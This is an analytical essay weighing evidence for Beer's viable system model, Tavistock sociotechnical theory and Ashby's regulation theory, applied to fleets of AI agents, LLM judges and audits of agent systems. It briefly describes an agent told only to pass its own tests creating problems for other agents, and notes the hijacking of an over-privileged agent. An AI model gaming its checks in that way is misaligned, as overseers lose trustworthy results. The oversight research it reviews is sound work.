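Beer wanted his model to be open to refutation, but he tested it by mapping new systems onto it and checking whether the same relations held. Richard Foss used this method and found that the model fitted cells, annual plants and honeybee colonies. Beer counted these results in the model's favour.

Beckford also uses the model to interpret Ricardo Semler's company, where subordinates evaluated their managers and staff voted on some important decisions. Semler had not explicitly used the model, but Beckford found its principles relatively easy to see there. He matches the company's coordinators to System 2, its anonymous staff surveys to the audit channel and its votes to System 5. If the company had failed, a critic could have used the same facts to argue that it lacked a proper System 3.

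Supporters also disagree about how to interpret the model. Jackson reads it as a set of structural laws that an organisation must obey once it has chosen a purpose. Espejo and Roger Harnden treat it as an aid to conversation about complex problems. If it is an aid to conversation, an organisation's bankruptcy could not refute it, but a trial could still show that the conversations were not useful.

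Beer's own claim is of the first kind, and it is specific enough to be disproved. If the five functions are necessary and sufficient, no organisation can go on existing independently without all five, and none that has them all should die while its surroundings stay within the range it was built for. One clear exception to either statement would disprove the claim, provided that researchers had defined a missing function beforehand. For example, they could define a company as having no System 4 if nobody has had time or money to study its market for two years. That would rule out Beer's reply that System 4 must be present but scattered across the organisation.

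A workable study could follow several hundred companies from their first year. Assessors who did not know how the companies were doing would score them on the model's functions, using documents and staff interviews, and researchers would later check public records to see which companies had closed. Takeovers would need separate treatment, because a thriving company may be sold for a high price. If companies without a System 4 survived as often as similar companies with one, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the function is necessary. The researchers should also score ordinary good management, such as careful budgeting and prompt handling of complaints. If that score predicted survival just as well, and adding Beer's functions did not improve the prediction, managers would have little reason to learn the model.

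Beer also proposed a team of organisational pathologists who would rush to a failing organisation, try to revive it, and carry out a post-mortem if they could not. This would at least add failures to the evidence, but investigators who already know that an organisation has failed will easily find faults in its System 4 to explain the failure.

Beer's claims about diagnosis would be easier to test. He wrote that a knowledgeable user of the model can find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, often including some that people have deliberately hidden. Analysts trained in the model and experienced consultants who had never heard of it could each spend a day in the same companies, then write a sealed list of the problems they expect to surface within two years. If the consultants' lists proved just as accurate, Beer's five functions might still be necessary for survival, but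 there would be no case for using them as a diagnostic tool.

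## What does sociotechnical systems theory advise, and how good is its evidence?

Sociotechnical systems theory holds that designers must plan the social and technical sides of work together. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed it from 1949, mainly in coal mines. Like Beer's model, it favours groups that regulate themselves, and writers on AI agents draw on it too. One clear advantage over Beer's model is that its founders measured the output of people who worked as they recommended and of people who did not.

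### Two ways of working a coal face

In the late 1940s, output in Britain's newly nationalised mines was not keeping up with mechanisation. Trist recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that miners were leaving for factories and that absence averaged 20%. Before mechanisation, small groups had often handled the whole job of getting coal. The longwall method used machines on a much longer face and split the job into single tasks over three shifts, and supervisors had to coordinate the work.

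Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the effects on the men in a 1951 paper. They had also visited a seam in South Yorkshire where groups swapped jobs and shifts with little supervision and produced a lot of coal. The regional coal board objected to any mention of these groups in the paper, because it thought their method would never work on longwalls and would only raise miners' hopes.

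The Tavistock team found in Durham that self-managing groups did work on longwalls. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. On the conventional face, each of 14 groups did one task and earned its own pay. On the "composite" face, the men shared all the jobs, drew up their own rota and split their pay equally.

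| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38 | 41 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Time spent on work outside the normal cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the first lost cut | 12 | 65 |

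Most of the extra work on the conventional face came from one group making work for another. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and took little care in setting the roof supports, which the next shift had to move. Nobody complained much, because management paid for the extra work too. Trist and colleagues put unavoidable interruptions at 7% of working time and this "made work" at 25%. Supervisors spent much of their day bargaining over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven items on the composite face.

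The raw output figures exaggerate the difference. The composite face produced 51% more per man, but it had a thicker layer of coal and better haulage. When each face's output is measured against what it could have produced, the composite face's advantage falls to about 22%. This figure may be slightly too low, since the conventional face's haulage was poor partly because managers kept taking men off maintenance to get late cycles back on schedule.

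Pay is a harder problem because the comparison can't separate the effect of self-management from the effect of a better pay scheme. On the composite face, 42% of possible earnings depended on output, and all the men shared these earnings, so each gained when the whole cycle went well. Trist wrote in 1981 that the faces in what appears to be the same comparison differed only in work organisation, which is more than the original report supports. According to that report, one face of each kind cannot establish the size of the effect, and the best conventional faces probably beat the worst composite ones.

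A second comparison was between two composite teams that worked adjacent panels in the same pit under the same pay agreement. The men on No. 1 Panel mostly stuck to one job, while those on No. 2 Panel rotated. No. 2 Panel extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, but the difference in absence was clearer. When the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel and barely changed on No. 2, where the men could share the worst jobs. The small difference in output doesn't prove that pay caused most of the gap in the first comparison, because these two teams also differed much less in how they organised their work than the teams in that comparison did.

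### Four principles

Joint optimisation is the theory's central principle. Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, argued that improving only the technical or only the social side makes the whole work less well than it could. Suppose a mine produces 100 tons a day. New machines alone would cut output to 95, because nobody coordinates the specialised crews, and shared jobs alone would raise it to 105, but both together would raise it to 130. A manager who tried the machines first would reject them. The principle matters only if such interactions are large, and measuring them requires testing all four combinations of old and new machinery and jobs. The first coal comparison covered only two, because both coal faces used the same machinery.

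Minimum critical specification means prescribing only what is essential about a job. On both composite panels, management decided which jobs needed filling and the team decided who filled them.

The theory also advises correcting deviations where they arise. When the cuttermen on a composite face fell behind, the fillers finished the cutting and then did their own work. On the conventional face, managers had to send in extra men or pay another group to catch up.

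But the second comparison complicates this advice. On No. 1 Panel, each shift insisted that it clear any inherited delay before the next shift arrived, while on No. 2 Panel two or three shifts shared the job. No. 2 had less absence and slightly higher output. Responsibility for correcting a deviation evidently belonged with the team as a whole, and not always with the shift that encountered it.

Emery distinguished two ways a system can keep working when a part fails. It can have redundant parts, meaning spares, or redundant functions, meaning members who can each do several jobs. Suppose five jobs need doing and each worker is absent one day in ten, independently of the others. With five specialists, all the jobs are covered on 59% of days. Adding a spare for each specialist raises this to 95% but takes ten people. Seven people who can each do any of the jobs cover all five on 97% of days.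 But they cost more to train, and the company must pay for skills it doesn't use every day.

### How well the principles have done since

Reviews of workplace experiments are generally favourable. *Psychological approaches to productivity improvement* (Katzell and Guzzo, 1983) reviewed 207 American experiments with 11 kinds of programme and found that 87% reported an improvement in at least one measure of productivity. Sociotechnical design was among the kinds that succeeded most often. But improvement in at least one measure is a generous standard. If a programme had no effect and was judged on three independent measures, each as likely to rise as to fall, at least one would rise 87.5% of the time. The reviewers may have required more than a bare rise, but the 87% may still be inflated because experimenters tend not to publish their failures.

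A meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes across studies, is more informative. Guzzo, Jette and Katzell (1985), in *The Effects of Psychologically Based Intervention Programs on Worker Productivity*, found an average productivity gain of nearly half a standard deviation. If output follows a bell curve, that would move an average worker to about the 69th percentile. But this average covers all 11 kinds of programme, including training and financial incentives.

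Rafik Beekun's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) combined 17 studies of sociotechnical changes. Productivity rose more where workgroups were fully autonomous, as the theory predicts, and the pattern over time did not suggest that workers had improved only briefly because they were getting attention. But productivity also rose more where the company added financial incentives. Programmes that included new technology produced smaller gains, which fits poorly with the theory's main advice to change the technical and social sides together. New machines may take longer to raise productivity, or companies may have bought them where the problems were worst.

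In *Job redesign*, Kelly (1979) argued that successful redesigns improved most workers' performance through changes in pay, tighter control, job cuts and better methods, not by making the work more satisfying. Workers often had to work harder or lost their jobs as a result. Kelly tested this account against published cases and his own, and judged that it explained them better than the established theories, though he acknowledged weaknesses in his method.

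The coal study partly fits his account. The pay scheme changed, and one of the three second-line supervisors was no longer needed. But the composite face had three more workers than the conventional one, so staff cuts at the face can't explain its higher output per man.

In 1986, Toby Wall and colleagues published a long field experiment with autonomous groups in a British factory, and its results are consistent with Kelly's argument. Workers became and remained more satisfied with the work itself, but their motivation and performance did not clearly improve. The company gained mainly because it needed fewer supervisors. Morgeson and colleagues list this experiment among several with mixed results, and they also cite others that found benefits and one that found harm. They suspect that many companies introduced teams where the work did not need them.

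The method also spread less than its founders expected. At the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, group working lasted in the weaving sheds with automatic looms but gradually disappeared from those without them. In Norway, three of four major experiments survived, but few other Norwegian firms copied them. Trist blamed managers' reluctance to share power and, drawing on psychoanalysis, "envious attacks" on the innovators. Managers do dislike giving up power, but envy could explain the failure of any innovation, good or bad. Some firms may have decided that the likely gains were too small to justify the upheaval.

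Self-managing human teams often help, particularly when their pay rewards the joint result, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the gain comes from autonomy.

### De Sitter's answer to a gap in Beer's model

The Dutch sociologist Ulbo de Sitter turned similar ideas into a method for dividing up an organisation. *Cybernetically sound organizational structures II* (Achterbergh and Vriens, 2011) argues that this method fills a gap in Beer's model, which lists what an organisation must be able to do but not how to group the work so that the organisation can do it.

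De Sitter described an organisation's structure using seven parameters. Three concern how the organisation divides its productive work, and four concern how it divides control and separates control from that work. He advised keeping all seven low. When the first parameter, functional concentration, is low, each kind of order has its own flow of work from start to finish, instead of every order passing through the same specialised departments.

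The fleet of 20 coding agents that maintains an online shop might handle four kinds of request, each of which goes through design, writing, testing and release. If one group of agents does all the testing, a fault in that group holds up all four kinds, but the same fault holds up only one if each kind has its own group that also does its own testing. Each of these groups can also fix its own problems without asking another group with different priorities.

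De Sitter's method matters most when a diagnosis with Beer's model has found a fault. When the payments and checkout agents keep undoing each other's price formats, for example, the remedy under Beer's model is better coordination between them. De Sitter would first ask whether one unit could do both jobs, which would leave much less to coordinate. Achterbergh and Vriens argue more generally that when units depend less on one another, coordination and internal control have fewer disturbances to handle, and managers have more time to plan.

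They argue for this as a hypothesis and report no trial. The advice to keep the parameters low also has to be weighed against cost. A hospital that gave every ward its own scanner would make the wards more independent but have less money for nurses. Duplication is cheaper with software agents, since a company can copy a testing agent in seconds, though it still has to pay for the computing. De Sitter's advice may therefore suit agents better than hospitals.

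### When people work with agents

Where people and agents work together, the theory applies much as its founders wrote it. Emery held that people need variety in their work, a chance to learn, decisions of their own to make, recognition, a sense that the work means something, and some prospect of a desirable future. A person who approves agents' code changes all day gets very little of this. Under the theory, the company should redesign that job when it introduces the agents. Perhaps each person could run one part of the shop with agents' help, from choosing what to fix to releasing the result. The company could then compare how many planted faults people catch, and how many people resign, under each arrangement.

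In *From Replacement to Orchestration*, Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues (2026) apply joint optimisation to corporate research. In their model, HARMONY, agents do the routine work while scientists frame questions and interpret results. Each agent has an "autonomy wallet", a set budget of computing, time, money, access to data and authority. When the agent exhausts it, a person has to step in. This is close to minimum critical specification, because the company sets the limits and leaves the steps to the agent.

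The evidence for HARMONY is thin. It consists of four interviews, four scenarios for the year 2040 and comparisons with documented projects. Three of the four people interviewed also co-wrote the paper. Boussaid and colleagues cite a report that developers rewrote or reverted 39% more code soon after release in projects that used AI heavily. This is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that HARMONY solves it. They also propose a new measure of productivity, Orchestration Leverage, but don't show that any company using HARMONY scores better on it.

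*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) revises eight sociotechnical rules of thumb using 18 papers on AI guidelines. Herrmann and his colleagues had checked the earlier version against 306 problems from 13 cases, only one of which involved AI. That check tested whether the rules covered the problems people had, and the revision is a literature review, so neither measured whether following the rules solves problems. One specific recommendation is that people should be able to interrupt an AI process and control it closely for a while without shutting it down. A company could test this by comparing such a control with a plain stop button and measuring how often people intervene and how much finished work they lose.

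### When agents work alone

Much of the original case for sociotechnical design does not apply to teams made up only of AI agents. Agents do not miss work when conditions are bad, so the drop in absence, one of the clearest benefits in the mines, has no obvious counterpart. Agents also do not resign, so there is no need to rotate their jobs to retain them.

The part of the coal study about pay applies better to agents. Agents have no wages, but they have instructions, and developers often score them during training. An agent told only to make its own tests pass is much like a cutterman paid by the yard. It has no reason to avoid creating problems for the next agent. So the explanation Kelly offered as a criticism of the theory may be more useful to agent designers than the theory's own.

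Redundant functions take almost no extra work to provide, because copies of one language model can all attempt the same jobs. But the calculation for five jobs assumed independent absences, and copies tend to fail together, so a team of seven may be no safer than a team of five. Redundancy also conflicts with normal security practice, which is to give each program only the access it needs. If every agent can take over payments, an attacker who hijacks one can reach the payments system.

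The advice to correct deviations where they arise can be tested on teams of agents. Engineers already try to detect faults early, so the distinctive part of the advice is the authority to repair them. An experimenter could give two sets of teams the same tasks, the same amount of computing and the same planted faults. In one set, an agent that finds a fault in another's work may repair it at once and tell the others. In the other, it must report the fault to the orchestrator, which assigns the repair. The experimenter would measure the Tavistock team's "made work", here the share of computing that agents use to redo or repair something because of another agent's fault. If the advice is right, this share should be lower in the teams that repair faults directly. The experimenter should also count the new faults that repairs introduce, because an agent may "fix" code it has misunderstood.

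Minimum critical specification predicts that a short brief should have its biggest advantage over a detailed plan when something the plan took for granted has changed, and might have none otherwise. To test this, an experimenter would first write down what counts as essential. The orchestrator would then give some agents a detailed plan, and others only the goal, the required formats and a list of forbidden actions. In half of the tasks, the experimenter would change something the plan assumed, such as the version of a software library, and then measure the share of finished programs that pass tests the agents have never seen. If the detailed plan did at least as well on both the altered and unaltered tasks, the principle would have failed for these agents.

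## Do AI judges work better when they meet Ashby's requirements?

Companies increasingly use one language model, the judge, to check the output of another. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) treated such a judge as a regulator and tested predictions derived from Ashby's theory. Giving the judge the right evidence usually helped a good deal, but most of the numerical predictions failed.

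### Sensing the error or its cause

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby contrasted a mouse with a thermostat. The mouse can run for its hole when it notices a cat coming, so it responds to the cause of the trouble before any harm occurs. A thermostat on a water bath can't respond to someone approaching with a cold flask, because it gets no information until the water begins to cool. Ashby called the thermostat an error-controlled regulator and showed that this kind can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about whatever is disturbing the bath.

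Conant and Ashby later called error control primitive and inferior. A cause-controlled regulator, which senses the disturbance directly, can in principle be perfect. Their example is a cow, whose skin senses cold air before its blood cools. But Ashby also thought error control was very important in practice, since small errors can provide the information needed to prevent large ones.

Kumar and colleagues call a judge error-controlled if it receives only the output, and cause-controlled if it also receives the source material. In one of their examples, the question was what people typically pay to build an extra storey onto a home. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the answer, because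 one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The match with Ashby's theory is loose. A thermostat can measure the error, but the uninformed judge in this example could not detect it. Ashby also held that someone must specify the acceptable outcomes before regulation can begin. In some of the experiments, the uninformed judge did not receive the task, so it lacked the target as well as the cause.

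### What the judge needs to see

The study used seven public benchmarks covering summaries, translation, question answering, instruction following and arithmetic. In the main comparison, each judge assessed the same output with and without the source, with nothing else changed. The source was whatever the output had to be consistent with, such as a news article or the user's instructions. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Many of the other experiments used only Gemini.

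On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people have marked the errors, Opus had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while Gemini, a cheaper and less capable model, scored 0.336 with it. F1 combines recall (the share of real errors found) with precision (the share of complaints that are correct), and a perfect judge would score 1. On 1,100 claims from another benchmark, the three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, and guessing scores 0.5.

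These two results are the safest in the study because they rely on the benchmarks' own labels and scoring rules. Another result depends on the method used to match the judge's complaints to errors. When a small language model did the matching, the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The source hardly helped with summaries of long documents, and it made the judge worse at finding errors in translations from English into German and Russian.

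Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, and it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. The test still missed the target they had set, because false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. The 98% is also less impressive given that the judge kept 94% of its recall when it received everything except those sentences. Its false complaints nearly tripled in that case, so measuring only recall would hide how much it matters which part of the source the judge gets.

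Extra material could also do harm. On news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge apparently started flagging accurate sentences because the human summary omitted those points. On questions with a single right answer, however, the reference answer worked better than the source, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 against 0.852.

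### When a system acts on the judge's report

In a second set of experiments, the system revised its output after reading the judge's report, and an automatic checker scored the revision. The table shows the results with Gemini as the judge.

| | Instruction following (constraints met) | Question answering (correct answers) | Arithmetic (correct solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
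| After an uninformed judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After an informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After the checker's own report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction-following test had 1,664 constraints, such as a required length or keyword. When the system revised using the uninformed judge's reports, it fixed 90 violations and broke 331 constraints it had previously met. When it was only asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller sample, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of uninformed feedback and to 68% after three.

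This test was extreme because the uninformed judge saw none of the instructions, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a more realistic version. The judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, which a company might put in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. The harm also appeared in all three tests when Haiku replaced Gemini as the judge, though for arithmetic it was close to the margin of error.

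The case for informed feedback is weaker. On instruction following, the informed judge and the bare request differed by about one point, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the judge did better. On arithmetic, the bare request did the most harm, perhaps because the model had nothing further to check its work against and changed correct answers.

The choice of judge also mattered more than the study's headline suggests. On question answering, giving the Gemini judge the source improved the result by 5 points, and replacing it with a Haiku judge that also had the source added another 14. Giving a judge the source is evidently not enough if the judge uses it badly.

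The checker did best in all three columns, although it sensed only errors. This is consistent with Conant and Ashby's low opinion of error control, because their argument concerns errors in the final outcome, and the checker found errors in a draft, while the system could still correct them. A designer who can check drafts reliably has little reason to worry about the limits of error control.

### The score for the theory

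Kumar and colleagues wrote 37 predictions containing 83 clauses, most with a numerical threshold. They tested 81 of the clauses, and 32 met their threshold. Of the 81, 50 went in the predicted direction, 13 showed no clear effect and 18 went the opposite way. The predictions that held were mostly qualitative, for example that judges would do better with the source and that acting on uninformed reports would do harm.

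Every attempt to use information theory to measure individual questions failed. For example, the researchers estimated how much the source reduced uncertainty about each answer, and expected it to help most where the reduction was largest. They predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.20 and found 0.02, partly because most questions had the highest uncertainty the measure could register, which left little variation to correlate.

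Channel capacity, the amount of information a report can carry, predicted results no better. Kumar and colleagues varied the form of the report and measured the change in constraints met.

| Form of the report | Change in constraints met (percentage points) | Satisfied constraints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 | Does not apply |
| List of constraint identifiers | +1.3 | 60.5% |
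| Free text | +5.9 | 51.9% |
| Checker's list of failures | +7.4 | 1.2% |

A score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.32 bits, yet it worked better than a list of identifiers, which can carry more. The checker's list of defects helped most, although it produced fewer distinct reports than the other defect lists. A request to revise that named no defect did as well as free text.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of the reports mattered more than the number of bits. They noticed this pattern in their data after a different predicted order had proved wrong. They then correctly predicted it for both question answering and arithmetic, but each test compared only three kinds of report, so a random guess at the order would be right one time in six. One of the three was the checker's report, which is accurate by construction.

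Ashby's theorem sets only an upper limit, so these results don't refute it, but the assumption that capacity was holding these judges back was wrong. Stating the goal first, another of Ashby's requirements, cut the share of satisfied constraints that the judge wrongly flagged from 55% to 41%, but it did not improve the revised output.

The results clearly reversed three predictions. The judge did worse when it was given the source text in translation, the user's question, or an instruction to restate the source before judging. Adding the question, for example, lowered balanced accuracy from 0.790 to 0.645. Ashby advised maximizing the useful information that reaches a regulator. An ideal regulator could ignore whatever it didn't need, but these language models often could not, so following his advice literally might have made them worse.

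The study itself also warrants caution. All three authors work at Hosho, a company whose products include a tool that reviews the prompts of AI agents, according to devops-actions' *Hosho Prompt Reviewer* (2026). Such a business would benefit from evidence that a model's inputs matter more than the model. The researchers recorded their predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. They had also seen some of the news-summary results before they predicted the effect of a reference summary, though they disclose this and, to their credit, list every failure.

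### Did the advice need Ashby?

The idea that a judge needs the evidence is common sense. An editor who checks a translation asks for the original. Some existing tools already gave judges the passages that a system had retrieved, and *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had found that a language model with a reference answer could judge accurately even when its own first answer to the question was wrong.

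The harm from uninformed feedback is less obvious, because a poor review might simply have no effect. Earlier research had found that language models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback. Kumar and colleagues add a comparison with no feedback at all, and they measure how the damage grows over several rounds. Both additions are useful to anyone building a system that revises its own work.

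The strongest reason to credit Ashby is a prediction about reference summaries. Kumar and colleagues classed a reference as a form of error control and correctly predicted that judges would do worse with one than with the article. But a reference answer to a question with one correct answer is also a form of error control, and judges did better with it than with the source. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that a reference misleads the judge when other answers would also be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues write that "the framing should not be read as having produced" their findings, though they credit it with suggesting where to look.

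Someone could also test whether the theory deserves that credit by describing the 81 set-ups to engineers who have never read Ashby and asking them to predict the direction of each result. If the engineers also got about 50 right, the theory would have added nothing to the predictions, though it might still have prompted some of the experiments.

### A single audit and a changing fleet

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that a one-time audit is "in the wrong class" to be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because agents that choose their own steps keep producing new behaviour after the audit. He presents no measurements. He calls the argument an application of Ashby's law, not a proof, and grades it as a defensible inference that others could contest. *The CASE Framework* repeats the argument without these reservations.

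The conclusion is right, but the reason is a lack of current information and of another chance to act, rather than a shortage of possible responses. Suppose an auditor checks the online shop's 20 agents in January, and the company replaces their language model in March. Even an auditor with a thousand remedies in January could not use them to fix a fault that first appears in March. Chin and colleagues describe this better, because they count how often a system can intervene as part of its variety. Conant and Ashby come closest to supporting the argument directly when they remark that a system whose statistics change over time needs a model that changes too.

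A company still has to decide how often to audit, and Ashby's law doesn't help with that. If faults appear at random times and every audit finds them all, a fault will last 15 days on average with an audit every 30 days, and three and a half days with weekly audits. The company can weigh the damage over that time against the cost of the extra audits. A single audit can also have a lasting benefit if it leads to a permanent safeguard, such as automatic rollback, but the continuing oversight then comes from the safeguard.

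Janssen's main argument is about legal evidence, and Janssen cites Ashby only as further support. Suppose one agent reads confidential documents about a merger and another sends messages to a trading desk, both with permission. A log of these actions isn't enough to establish whether confidential information reached the traders. The record must also identify the documents as confidential and trace where their contents went. Janssen derives this requirement from the legal questions themselves.

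Janssen also plans to test his requirement. One panel of experts would receive a plain log, a second would also get a record of how information flowed, and a third would get both and the legal category of each item. If the first panel answered questions about information flow as well as the third, Janssen accepts that his requirement would be false or trivial. He had reported no results by July 2026.

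## Do experiments on teams of AI agents support the advice on coordination?

Beer's viable system model implies three predictions about coordination in a fleet of coding agents. Agents that share work should do better with a light means of preventing clashes. A team should do worse if its orchestrator interferes more than the common task requires. An inspector who looks directly at the work should catch faults that the agents leave out of their own reports. Researchers compared many kinds of agent team in 2025 and 2026, and developers described their experience of running dozens or hundreds of coding agents. None of them set out to test Beer's advice, so their experiments match it only roughly.

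### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest controlled comparison comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks, tools and prompts to a single agent and to four kinds of team:

- Three agents worked without any contact, and a program joined their answers together without comparing them.
- Three agents debated their answers with each other for three rounds.
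- An orchestrator divided the task among three agents and checked their results, for up to five rounds.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also some direct contact between the agents.

They tested all five arrangements with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on two others, for a total of 260 configurations. The strongest models from each developer were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, so each member had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

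The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks, and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Task and benchmark | Single agent | No contact | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
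| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered success by 19.2% and unconnected agents raised it by 1.7%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

The records of individual attempts suggest that the results differ so much because some tasks divide more naturally than others. On financial questions, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. Crafting a diorite wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks in place and craft. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing.

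Teams also took more turns than a single agent: 58% more for unconnected agents, 263% more for debating agents, 285% more for orchestrated agents and 515% more for hybrid teams. With a fixed token budget, more turns leave less reasoning for each. The budgets may not have been equal, though. Kim and colleagues also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the orchestrated team, even though their average success rates were almost the same, so the two can't have used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the budgets were matched for reasoning but not for messages.

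### How much weight the numbers can bear

In the study, unconnected agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. This is weaker evidence for central checking than it may seem, because the factors measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced. The single agent already failed at more than half of the tasks, so no team can have failed 17 times as often. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent.

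Error amplification did not significantly predict success in their regression, either by itself or in combination with the number of tools. It did in combination with the single agent's success rate, with more amplification going with worse results on tasks that a single agent did well. However, the researchers used one amplification factor per arrangement for every model and benchmark. The regression contains five other measures of the same kind, such as overhead and the number of agents, and five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of six measures. A designer can therefore learn little about errors in particular from these results.

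The full regression explains 37.3% of the variation in success on held-out configurations (cross-validated R²). A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full version is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing, but those configurations came from the same benchmarks used to fit the regression.

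Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Some of this is arithmetic, since a team can nearly triple a success rate of 35% but can't double one of 63%. The regression term for the threshold is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The analysis still supports the unsurprising finding that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The threshold did correctly predict whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though with only 20 tasks in each. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. That is about right, since debate still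 helped slightly on office tasks, where the single agent was well past 45%.

The results are somewhat different with stronger models. On web research, the best team beat a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2, 39% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The researchers picked the best of four teams after seeing the results, which favors teams, and the gain for GPT-5.2 amounts to three tasks in a hundred. But these results show no sign that better models had made teams useless. The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them. Even these models are about a year old and well behind the current ones, so the 45% figure may not hold today.

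### Keeping agents out of each other's way

Kim and colleagues did not really test System 2, Beer's coordination function. Their unconnected agents worked in isolation, so they had nothing to clash over, and their debating agents used debate to reach an answer rather than to prevent clashes. The hybrid team is the closest to Beer's design, because it had both a centre and direct contact between agents. Its rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the orchestrated team and 3.2% for the debating one. However, the hybrid team took six times as many turns as a single agent, so it lacked the light channel Beer wanted.

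Developers of coding agents are much closer to the problem Beer described, since their agents all change the same codebase. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on one project. According to its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the agents at first had to lock a shared file before changing it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking one. Cursor then let every agent read freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The new method was simpler and more robust. This switch is the closest thing to a comparison between heavy and light coordination, although Cursor later found deeper problems.

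Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), describes a smaller team at Anthropic. Sixteen agents with no orchestrator wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, in nearly 2,000 sessions and for about $20,000. *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)* explains that each agent usually took the next most obvious problem, while lock files and the version-control program Git handled conflicts. This worked until the agents reached the kernel. According to course slides from UT Austin, all sixteen then ran into the same bug, and their fixes overlapped and collided. More agents didn't help, but an oracle, a reliable outside source of correct results, did, because it let the harness give each agent different files. This approach is closer to De Sitter's advice on dividing up work than to Beer's on coordination.

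In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the largest team, which had 1,024 agents. They asked agents to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours without the internet. Each agent announces which part it is taking, settles any overlap by direct message, tests its work and merges it into the shared version. In one run, an agent that found another doing the same job switched to a complementary job. On the benchmark's five hardest tasks, one agent passed 19.31% of the tests, eight passed 20.68%, 32 passed 26.52% and 128 passed 28.78%. On one of those tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, 1,024 agents passed 55.06%, against 33.89% for a single agent.

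Each team had the same amount of time, but 128 agents could use up to 128 times as much computing as one. A fairer comparison would be with 128 separate attempts, keeping the best one. The results show that a very large team can work together with light coordination, but not how much of the gain comes from that coordination. Zhan and colleagues could find out by running the same 128 agents without announcements or messages and counting duplicated work and failed merges.

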